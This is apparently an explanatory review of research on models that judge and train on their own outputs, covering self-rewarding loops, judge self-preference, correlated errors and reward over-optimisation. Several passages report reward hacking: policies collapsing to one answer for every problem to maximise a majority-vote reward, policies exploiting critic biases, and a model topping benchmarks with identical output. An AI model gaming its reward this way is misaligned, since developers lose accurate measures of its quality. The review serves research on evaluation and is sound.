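Constitutional AI replaced the tens of thousands of labels that RLHF typically needs with about ten principles. These principles are still an external signal, because developers use them to specify the behaviour they want. People also supplied the helpfulness labels, the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and some worked examples. The paper therefore shows that a model can apply a stated rule to its own answers, which is easier than working out what the rule should be.

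### A labeller no larger than the policy

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly tested how much a labeller's strength matters. Their policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. A labeller read a post and two summaries, reasoned in writing about which was better and chose one. Smaller labellers were more easily swayed by the order of the summaries, so they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores to train the policy.

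People then compared the trained policy's summaries with those it wrote before this training.

| Source of the reward | Labeller's agreement with people | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 73% |
| PaLM 2 L, much larger than the policy | 78.0% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 XS, same size as the policy | 62.7% | 68% |
| PaLM 2 XS, scoring answers directly | – | 74% |

The small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, yet its policy did almost as well as the large labeller's (68% versus 71%, not a statistically significant difference). This would make sense if many of the small labeller's mistakes were random, since a reward model can average those out.

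The last row uses no separate reward model. PaLM 2 XS rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability it gives each number. If it gives 7 and 8 a 50% probability each, the average is 7.5. In a direct comparison, people preferred this policy's summaries to those of the other same-size policy 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some of the labeller's judgement may get lost when a reward model learns to imitate it, and a reward model trained on the original policy's answers becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

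The paper doesn't count its summarisation results as strict self-improvement, because the labeller had been trained to follow general instructions and the policy to summarise. For helpful conversation, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's answers 66% of the time. This is the cleanest evidence that a model's own judgement can improve it in a single round, although the reward came from ratings rather than critiques.

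Written reasoning improved the labels only slightly. With a basic prompt, it raised the large labeller's agreement with people by 1.2 to 1.4 points on the three tasks tested, and averaging over several chains of reasoning made agreement worse. Lee and colleagues also used human preferences in the labelling experiments, a few thousand per task, to find the instructions that worked best.

### One model that answers, scores and trains

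A natural next step is to let the improved model do the judging in the next round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 70B, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score of an answer y to a prompt x comes from the policy itself:

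score(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, and β is a constant. An answer's score rises as the policy becomes more likely to give it, compared with the reference copy. Lowering the loss therefore makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

The first model learned from two datasets built from human data. One contained 3,200 prompts with answers written by people. The other contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short critique and a score out of five. A model fine-tuned on the human answers wrote these judgements, and Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to filter them.

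After that, the model produced its own training data. It wrote four answers to each new prompt and judged each three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The second round started from the model produced by the first. Training only on the best answers did not help.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and how often each model ranked two human-written answers in the same order as people had.

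| Training | Win rate | Answer length, relative to first self-judging model | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | – | – | 65.1% |
| Human answers and judging examples | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| One round on its own preferences | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| Two rounds on its own preferences | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They themselves also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and the later models again did better.

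Win rates improved for most kinds of prompt but not for mathematics or logical reasoning. The two self-judged rounds also lowered accuracy on standard tests with definite answers, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

As a judge, the model gained 16.6 points overall, of which 13.6 came from the judging examples based on human rankings and three from its own preferences. Even a three-point gain is more than one might expect, because the self-generated pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues think the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

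How well a model judges can also depend heavily on the wording of the task. The model trained only on human answers ranked 65.1% of pairs correctly with a rubric that added a point for each quality an answer had. With a rubric that described five levels of quality, it ranked only 26.6% correctly, perhaps because it gave many answers the same score.

Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare answers from successive checkpoints so that they could decide when to stop training. Claude 2 had a win rate of 17.2% on the same test, well above the first model's 9.9%, so a stronger model influenced the result, though only by helping to choose between versions.

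### Adding a judge of judgements

If the policy keeps improving while the judge hardly does, the gap between them closes and the gains stop. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by training the judge as well. A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers prompts, judges its answers, and acts as a "meta-judge" that decides which of two judgements of the same answer is more accurate.

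The model first learned to judge from Yuan and colleagues' examples. Then, in every round, it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare its judgements of that answer in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. They converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The highest- and lowest-rated judgements became a preference pair for training the judge.

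The researchers also changed how they chose pairs of answers, to stop answers from growing longer. Each pair had the shortest answer with a score near the top as the preferred one and the longest answer with a score near the bottom as the rejected one.

The table compares this method with a version of Self-Rewarding that has similar length control. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for length. Agreement is measured against people's rankings of human-written answers.

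| Round | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Win rate, Self-Rewarding | Judge's agreement, Meta-Rewarding | Judge's agreement, Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 34.9% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 35.5% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

The answers improved in all four rounds, and they were only 3% longer at the end than at the start. Length therefore explains much less of the improvement than it might for the original Self-Rewarding models. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and Self-Rewarding at 27.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so it isn't clear that judging the judgements helped on that test.

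The judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2 and ended where it had started. The researchers suggest that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which differ from the human-written ones in the test. They therefore also tested it on answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written before training. When each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the final Meta-Rewarding judge 64.5% of the time and with the final Self-Rewarding judge 64.4% of the time. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, the two judges agreed with it 57.4% and 53.0% of the time, respectively.

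The judge received its own training only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had become badly biased. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge initially preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, this rose to 98%. It also came to favour whichever judgement it read first.

A loop like this can magnify a small bias because the same weights do all three jobs. At first the meta-judge slightly prefers generous judgements. Training on its preferences makes the judge more generous, and the meta-judge then seems to treat generosity as a sign of accuracy. There are no human labels to show that a generous score was wrong. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell a good answer from a very good one.

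A larger outside judge would not necessarily have done better. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of their own model, to choose the answer pairs, the win rate after the first round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged its own answers. They suspect that Starling's bias toward long answers lowered the win rate.

Self-rewarding methods remain weak in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved only slightly on mathematical prompts, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes earlier self-rewarding methods as performing poorly there. The method in that paper has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers.

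### Majority vote as a reward

In mathematics, a model can also judge its answers by comparing them with each other. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each problem 32 times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. They repeated the vote with the current policy at every training step, so the labels changed as the policy did. The method uses no critiques, but it shows what can happen over hundreds of training steps when the only signal comes from the model.

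Shafayat and colleagues trained a policy on each of three sets of problems and tested it on recent competition problems from outside those sets. With each set, the policy's peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the sets, MATH and older AIME competition problems, the peak matched the best results of training with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with correct answers, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps and collapsed. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached. The policy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

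As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. The KL divergence from the original model also jumped, which means the policy was now writing very different text. After the collapse, its solutions were nearly random words followed by the same final answer for almost every problem.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

The reward measures only agreement, which helps as long as the most common answer is usually right. Suppose the policy gives just two answers to each problem, one right and one wrong, and favours one of them 60% of the time. On an easy set of problems, it favours the right answer in 70% of cases. Its accuracy before training is

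0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

If training makes the model always give its favoured answer, agreement rises from 60% to 100% and accuracy from 54% to 70%. On a hard set, where the model favours the right answer in only 30% of cases, accuracy falls from 46% to 30%. Agreement still rises from 60% to 100%, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell whether accuracy was rising or falling.

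*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a similar loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current policy gives it. Each round uses a version of DPO, with the current policy as the reference. Training pushes the new policy, π′, towards matching the old one's preference between any two answers A and B. Leaving out any scaling constant, a perfect match means

log(π′(A) / π(A)) − log(π′(B) / π(B)) = log π(A) − log π(B)

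Rearranging this gives

π′(A) / π′(B) = (π(A) / π(B))²

so each round squares the odds. If A and B are the only answers and A starts with a probability of 60%, its odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, then about 5.1, then about 25.6. Its probability is 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The policy converges on A whether or not A is right. This is sharpening with the answer's probability as the self-reward.

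Sharpening explains why accuracy might level off or fall on hard problems, but not why the policy's answers would stop depending on the problem and all become the same. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward. They don't trace how the policy learns to do this, but it could happen as follows.

1. The policy faces a problem it can't solve. Its 32 attempts give many different answers, and none of them appears more than three times except 0, which appears five times.
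2. Zero wins the vote, so the attempts that ended in 0 earn a reward and the others earn nothing.
3. Training makes those attempts more likely. Because the same weights handle every problem, the policy also becomes slightly more likely to answer 0 elsewhere.
4. On the next hard problem, 0 appears eight times and wins more easily. Eventually it wins on problems where the right answer used to lead.
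5. The policy answers 0 to everything. Agreement is now 100%, and accuracy equals the share of problems whose answer happens to be 0.

This shortcut earns little reward early in training, because the default answer, 0, rarely wins the vote on problems the policy can solve. A developer may therefore see a long period of real progress before the collapse. The collapse should come sooner on hard problems, where the default answer needs fewer votes to win because the other votes are scattered across many answers. This is consistent with the earlier collapse on DAPO.

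### What prevented or delayed the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point with correct answers for 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. This reintroduces an external signal, though a very small one.

They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, selected in two ways. The first uses the correct answers to measure how often the original model succeeds. The second needs no correct answers and keeps the problems where the largest share of attempts agree. With both selections, the policy went through the data three times without collapsing and did about as well as a policy trained with correct answers on the full set. The second method is more useful to a developer without an answer key, but it would keep a problem on which the model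 consistently gives the same wrong answer.

A third remedy was to take the majority votes once, from the original model, and never update them. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best achieved with updated votes. In the example, 0 can still be the label for the few problems where it was already the original model's most common answer, but it can't spread to the others because their labels are fixed. This prevents the collapse but leaves the original model's wrong labels in place.

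Accuracy did not collapse when the policy trained on a small set of test questions without their answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy soon gave the same answer to a given problem almost every time. When all 32 attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the algorithm gets no training signal, so the policy stops changing. With thousands of problems, the attempts always disagree on some, and those problems keep pushing the policy towards more agreement.

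All these experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already specialised in mathematics. They show that collapse can follow a large, genuine gain. It is unknown how soon collapse would happen in a much larger model, or in one that judges essays.

### Should the judge change with the policy?

Freezing the votes worked for Shafayat and colleagues. But a frozen judge can't adapt as the policy changes, and updating it may introduce the policy's faults.

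In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) used a judge that writes a critique describing what an answer lacks. A separate model converts the answer and the critique into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The more similar the two embeddings are, the higher the answer's score. This measure is questionable because a critique that names a serious omission may still resemble the answer if both are about the same subject. Its advantage is that it rarely produces ties. Similarity scores were equal in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 42.8% for scores from 1 to 10.

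They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several kinds of feedback and had GPT-4o mini compare 1,000 of each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Judge | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.9% |
| Scores from 1 to 10 | 50.1% |
| Critiques, judge updated with the policy | 51.3% |
| Critiques, judge frozen | 52.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a win rate by about 1.6 points, more than twice the gap between the frozen and updated judges. Stranges and Yang expected a frozen judge to give steadier training because its standards don't shift, but they present this as a hypothesis. Since the critiques didn't clearly beat random scores either, the experiment can't show which kind of judge is better.

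In Chu and colleagues' J-Zero experiments, where the policy improved substantially, an updated judge overtook a frozen one after three rounds. But the updated judge learned from labels based on how the answers had been produced, not from its own verdicts. In Meta-Rewarding, the judge learned from the model's own verdicts, and its agreement with people rose only briefly.

Together, these results suggest that updating the judge helps when an independent signal shows which of its verdicts were wrong. Without such a signal, freezing the judge looks safer, at least for a few rounds. No experiment has yet changed only this factor by comparing the same critique-writing model when it is frozen, updated on its own verdicts, and updated on independent labels.

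### Labels that support one another

Majority voting looks for agreement among answers to the same question, while *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) looks for it across a whole dataset. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. If the model has labelled many pairs of answers and one verdict doesn't fit the rest, the search tends to change it.

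Predictability alone would allow the same kind of shortcut as majority voting, because labels that are all "correct" are perfectly predictable. Wen and colleagues therefore add simple logical rules. For example, two different final answers to the same math problem can't both be right, and if answer A is better than answer B, B can't be better than A.

They trained a reward model on the resulting labels, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both outperformed versions that relied on human labels. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model can be trained without human preference labels or a stronger teacher. However, the method produces labels rather than critiques, and the result doesn't show that a second round would bring further gains.

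Wen and colleagues also report that the method doesn't work on long texts, because it has to show the model many examples at once. And it can only find distinctions that already stand out to the model. When they invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the unlabelled poems indicated that the sun was the criterion.

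## Which errors survive self-critique, and do benchmarks reveal them?

A critic is most likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself. Benchmarks rarely reveal this, because most of the answers in them come from other models. Benchmark scores also poorly predict what happens when a policy trains against the critic long enough to find answers the critic overrates.

### Shared blind spots in numbers

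Suppose a policy gets 20 out of 100 prompts wrong, and its critic approves all 80 right answers. If the critic misses 10% of the errors, whatever their kind, it also approves 2 wrong answers, which make up 2.4% of the 82 it approves. If it shares the policy's blind spots and misses 70% of the errors, it approves 14 wrong answers, which make up 14.9% of the 94 it approves.

Both critics could get the same benchmark score. The critic that misses 70% of its own policy's errors may miss only 10% of the benchmark's errors if those come from models with different weaknesses.

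### Do models favour their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles without telling them who had written each one. All three tended to pick their own. Some of this preference could be deserved, but not all of it. If two models judged accurately, the rates at which each picked its own summary over the other's would add up to 100%, as with 60% and 40%. For each pair of models, the actual rates added up to more than 100%.

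Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models' preference for that text increased as their recognition improved. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the summaries' author labels. These results suggest that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers don't claim to have proved it.

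Summaries have no right answer, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They found that strong models mostly favour their own answers because those answers are better. On MATH problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on the factual test MMLU. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

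That is close to the 70% in the worked example, even though the judge could compare its own answer with a correct one. However, it gave its verdict without reasoning first. Judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned before deciding, and models trained to reason at length favoured them least. This is encouraging for reward models that write critiques.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's preference for its own wrong answers depends on having written them. A judge that gets a question wrong may just find it hard, in which case it would also prefer another model's wrong answer. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. The table shows the average probability that judges voted for each over a better answer on MMLU. Chen and colleagues'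 figures differ somewhat because they are counts of verdicts.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, this control accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. The rest was concentrated in larger models and in certain tasks, such as MMLU and instruction following. Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce it and seemed to make it worse for Qwen models.

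The 90% shouldn't reassure someone training a policy, because a wrong answer does as much damage when the critic approves it because the question is too hard as when the critic recognises its own style. But hiding or rewriting the style can only help with errors that depend on authorship, while errors on hard questions call for a critic with knowledge the policy lacks.

Developers can easily avoid bias from authorship labels by not telling the critic that it is grading its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared in a blind test on a task that avoids differences in writing style. It returned when they labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

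Blind grading doesn't always prevent self-preference on ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight judges ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same tendency when judges check answers against a rubric, so written criteria don't remove it either.

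### Would a different model of equal strength help?

A different model has no answers of its own to favour, but it may still make the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency, a measure first used for image classifiers, compares how often two models are right or wrong together with what chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

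Suppose the policy and the critic each answer 80% of prompts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of prompts and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they instead share 14 of every 20 mistakes, they are both right on 74% and both wrong on 14%. Observed agreement is then 88%, and error consistency is 0.20/0.32, or about 0.63.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They then had nine judge models mark, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to hard questions. After correcting for accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it more. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model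 was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In one case, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and forecasts, so we don't know whether errors in critiques of essays overlap as much.

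A different model can still help. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found larger gains where the two made different mistakes. Some of the gain came on questions that the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels, so the weaker model supplied knowledge that the stronger one lacked. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues' judge did better when Mixtral wrote the first answers and critiques, and Liu and colleagues reduced GPT-4's bias by using a weaker assistant.

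Suppose the policy gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a copy of it misses 70% of those errors while a different model misses 50%. Replacing the copy with the different model would reduce the wrong answers that get through from 14 to 10. Requiring approval from both would let seven through if their misses were independent, or ten if the copy missed every error the other model did. It would also reject more right answers. A second model of equal strength is therefore useful, but it can't replace labels or tests, and it may become less useful as models improve.

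### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a policy that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three original models judged the trained copies against each other.

The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average for that student, the score for the pair is 20%.

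With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues then varied how the teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, were related to the models that judged their students.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
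| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judges did little better than guessing at recognising their students' writing. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the teachers had affected the text in detectable ways. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% in a test with a newer Gemini judge.

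Leakage was worst on subjective questions and least on mathematics. Training the student to copy a teacher's answers gave the 23.6%, while DPO on the teacher's preferences gave 5.2%. Most self-judging methods use DPO or reinforcement learning, which should limit leakage during training. But the same model or a closely related one shouldn't also grade the final result, because it would reward the policy for sounding familiar.

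### Answers that the critic overrates

Training makes a critic's mistakes more common, because answers the critic overrates get high rewards. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a flourish that leads the critic to give the answer ten out of ten when it deserves four, and no other answer scores above eight. If a developer samples four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping an answer with the flourish is about 4%. With 100 samples it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Reinforcement learning has the same effect and also makes the policy more likely to use the flourish in later answers.

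This is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human annotators. It labelled the data for other reward models, which then guided a policy, and it also graded the policy's answers. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

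gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, and is back at zero when d reaches 12.2. A developer who watched only the reward model's own score would have no reason to stop at the peak. More preference data changes α and β, but as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how.

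Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits policies trained with methods like DPO when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. The collapse under majority voting is a more extreme case.

These curves don't come from critics that explain their verdicts. The evidence on those critics comes mostly from fixed tests, which show what a policy could exploit but not how quickly it would find it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for 12 biases, such as favouring longer answers. Strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Skywork reward model, were highly susceptible to several of them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that style sways judges far more than answer order does. Three of its five judges favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter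 ones, and GPT-4o was neutral, so a mixed panel might cancel some of the length bias.

An answer can score well on automatic benchmarks without addressing the question. Chen and colleagues cite an attack in which a model achieved top win rates on them by giving the same output to every prompt.

A developer can't find such biases by collecting more verdicts from the same judge. Suppose the judge picks the answer with headings and bullet points 70% of the time. It may be biased toward the formatting, or better answers may happen to have more of it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, the developer can show the judge the same content with and without the formatting, or get some trusted labels.

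### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how much a judge can add to a small number of human labels. Their first result shows why some labels are necessary. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets all of those right plus another 5%, and model B gets them right plus another 10%. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95% and B scores 90%. B is the better model but scores lower, because each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

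A few human labels can correct this. Suppose the judge approves 88% of a policy's answers to 10,000 prompts. People check 200 of them and approve 82%, while the judge approves 90% of the same 200. The judge was eight points too generous on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 80%. This is more precise than the human labels alone if the judge's verdicts track them closely. If ρ is the correlation between the two, the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

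1 / (1 − ρ²)

however many verdicts it gives. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the multiplier therefore at most 2, if the judge agrees with people no more often than the policy is right. At best, then, 500 labels with the judge's help do the work of 1,000 without it.

The proof assumes that verdicts are either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that the estimate is correct on average. The limit is a best case. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with people 90% of the time. The judge could reach that agreement rate by approving everything, which would save no labels. It could also reach it by catching every error but rejecting a ninth of the right answers, which would cut the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 556.

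In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

Developers can get around the theorem on tasks where judging is easier than answering, because the judge can then be right more often than the policy. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises to four. But shared blind spots reduce this gain. In the example at the start of this section, the policy is right 80% of the time. The critic that misses a tenth of the policy's errors agrees with people on 98% of answers, and 122 labels with its help are as useful as 1,000 without it. The critic that misses 70% of the errors still agrees with people on 86% of answers, but the developer needs 745 labels to match the same 1,000.

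The theorem limits measurement but doesn't rule out improvement through training. The judge in the earlier example that was right only 55% of the time could still improve its policy, but it would be almost useless for measuring the improvement.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling well but those of PPO poorly. One possible explanation is over-optimisation. Best-of-N with a small N picks from answers the original policy would write, which resemble those in a benchmark. PPO changes the policy, which then produces answers unlike any in the benchmark.

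The average score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a critic makes. A critic that errs at random can get the same score as one that always approves invented citations, but only the second trains the policy to invent them.

Malik and colleagues tested scalar models, and only a few scattered comparisons cover judges that reason in writing. Lee and colleagues' large labeller was much more accurate than their small one, yet the resulting policies were about equally good. But the EnGRICH judge beat the verdict-only judge on benchmarks and also produced a better policy. Each study compared only two judges, which is too few to establish a relationship between judge accuracy and policy quality. Even a judge's agreement with people can lag behind its benchmark results, as it did for Self-Taught Evaluators on MT-Bench.

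A benchmark would be more informative if it included the current policy's own mistakes. Developers could then compare how often the critic misses these with how often it misses other models' mistakes on the same questions, as Roytburg and colleagues did. That would show how much being a copy of the policy weakens the critic, though not how accurate the critic would remain during training.

### What a convincing study would control

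To show that self-generated critiques can replace a stronger teacher, a study would need four controls.

1. Equal labels. The critique-based model and its scalar rival should train on the same pairs after the same filtering. It isn't clear that Critic-RM's comparison met this condition. The study should also disclose which models wrote the answers, labels and first critiques.
2. Equal computation. If the critic writes 32 critiques per answer, the rival should get a comparable budget, for example to sample more answers or to average several reward models. Xi and colleagues' comparison with a majority vote came close to this.
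3. Fresh human judgements. People should compare new answers from the finished policies without knowing which policy wrote them. Telling a 52% win rate from a tie takes about 2,400 comparisons. With a judge that agrees with people on 80% of such pairs, about 1,540 would do. The judge should come from a different model family than the critic, and answer length should be recorded and corrected for.
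4. A trained policy. The study should train a policy against each reward model, from several random starts, and continue until human ratings stop rising. Stopping after 100 steps could miss the point at which the policy begins to exploit the critic.

Another useful test would replace the critic with a different model that has the same benchmark accuracy and change nothing else. If the policy then improved more, the difference would show how much shared blind spots had limited its improvement.
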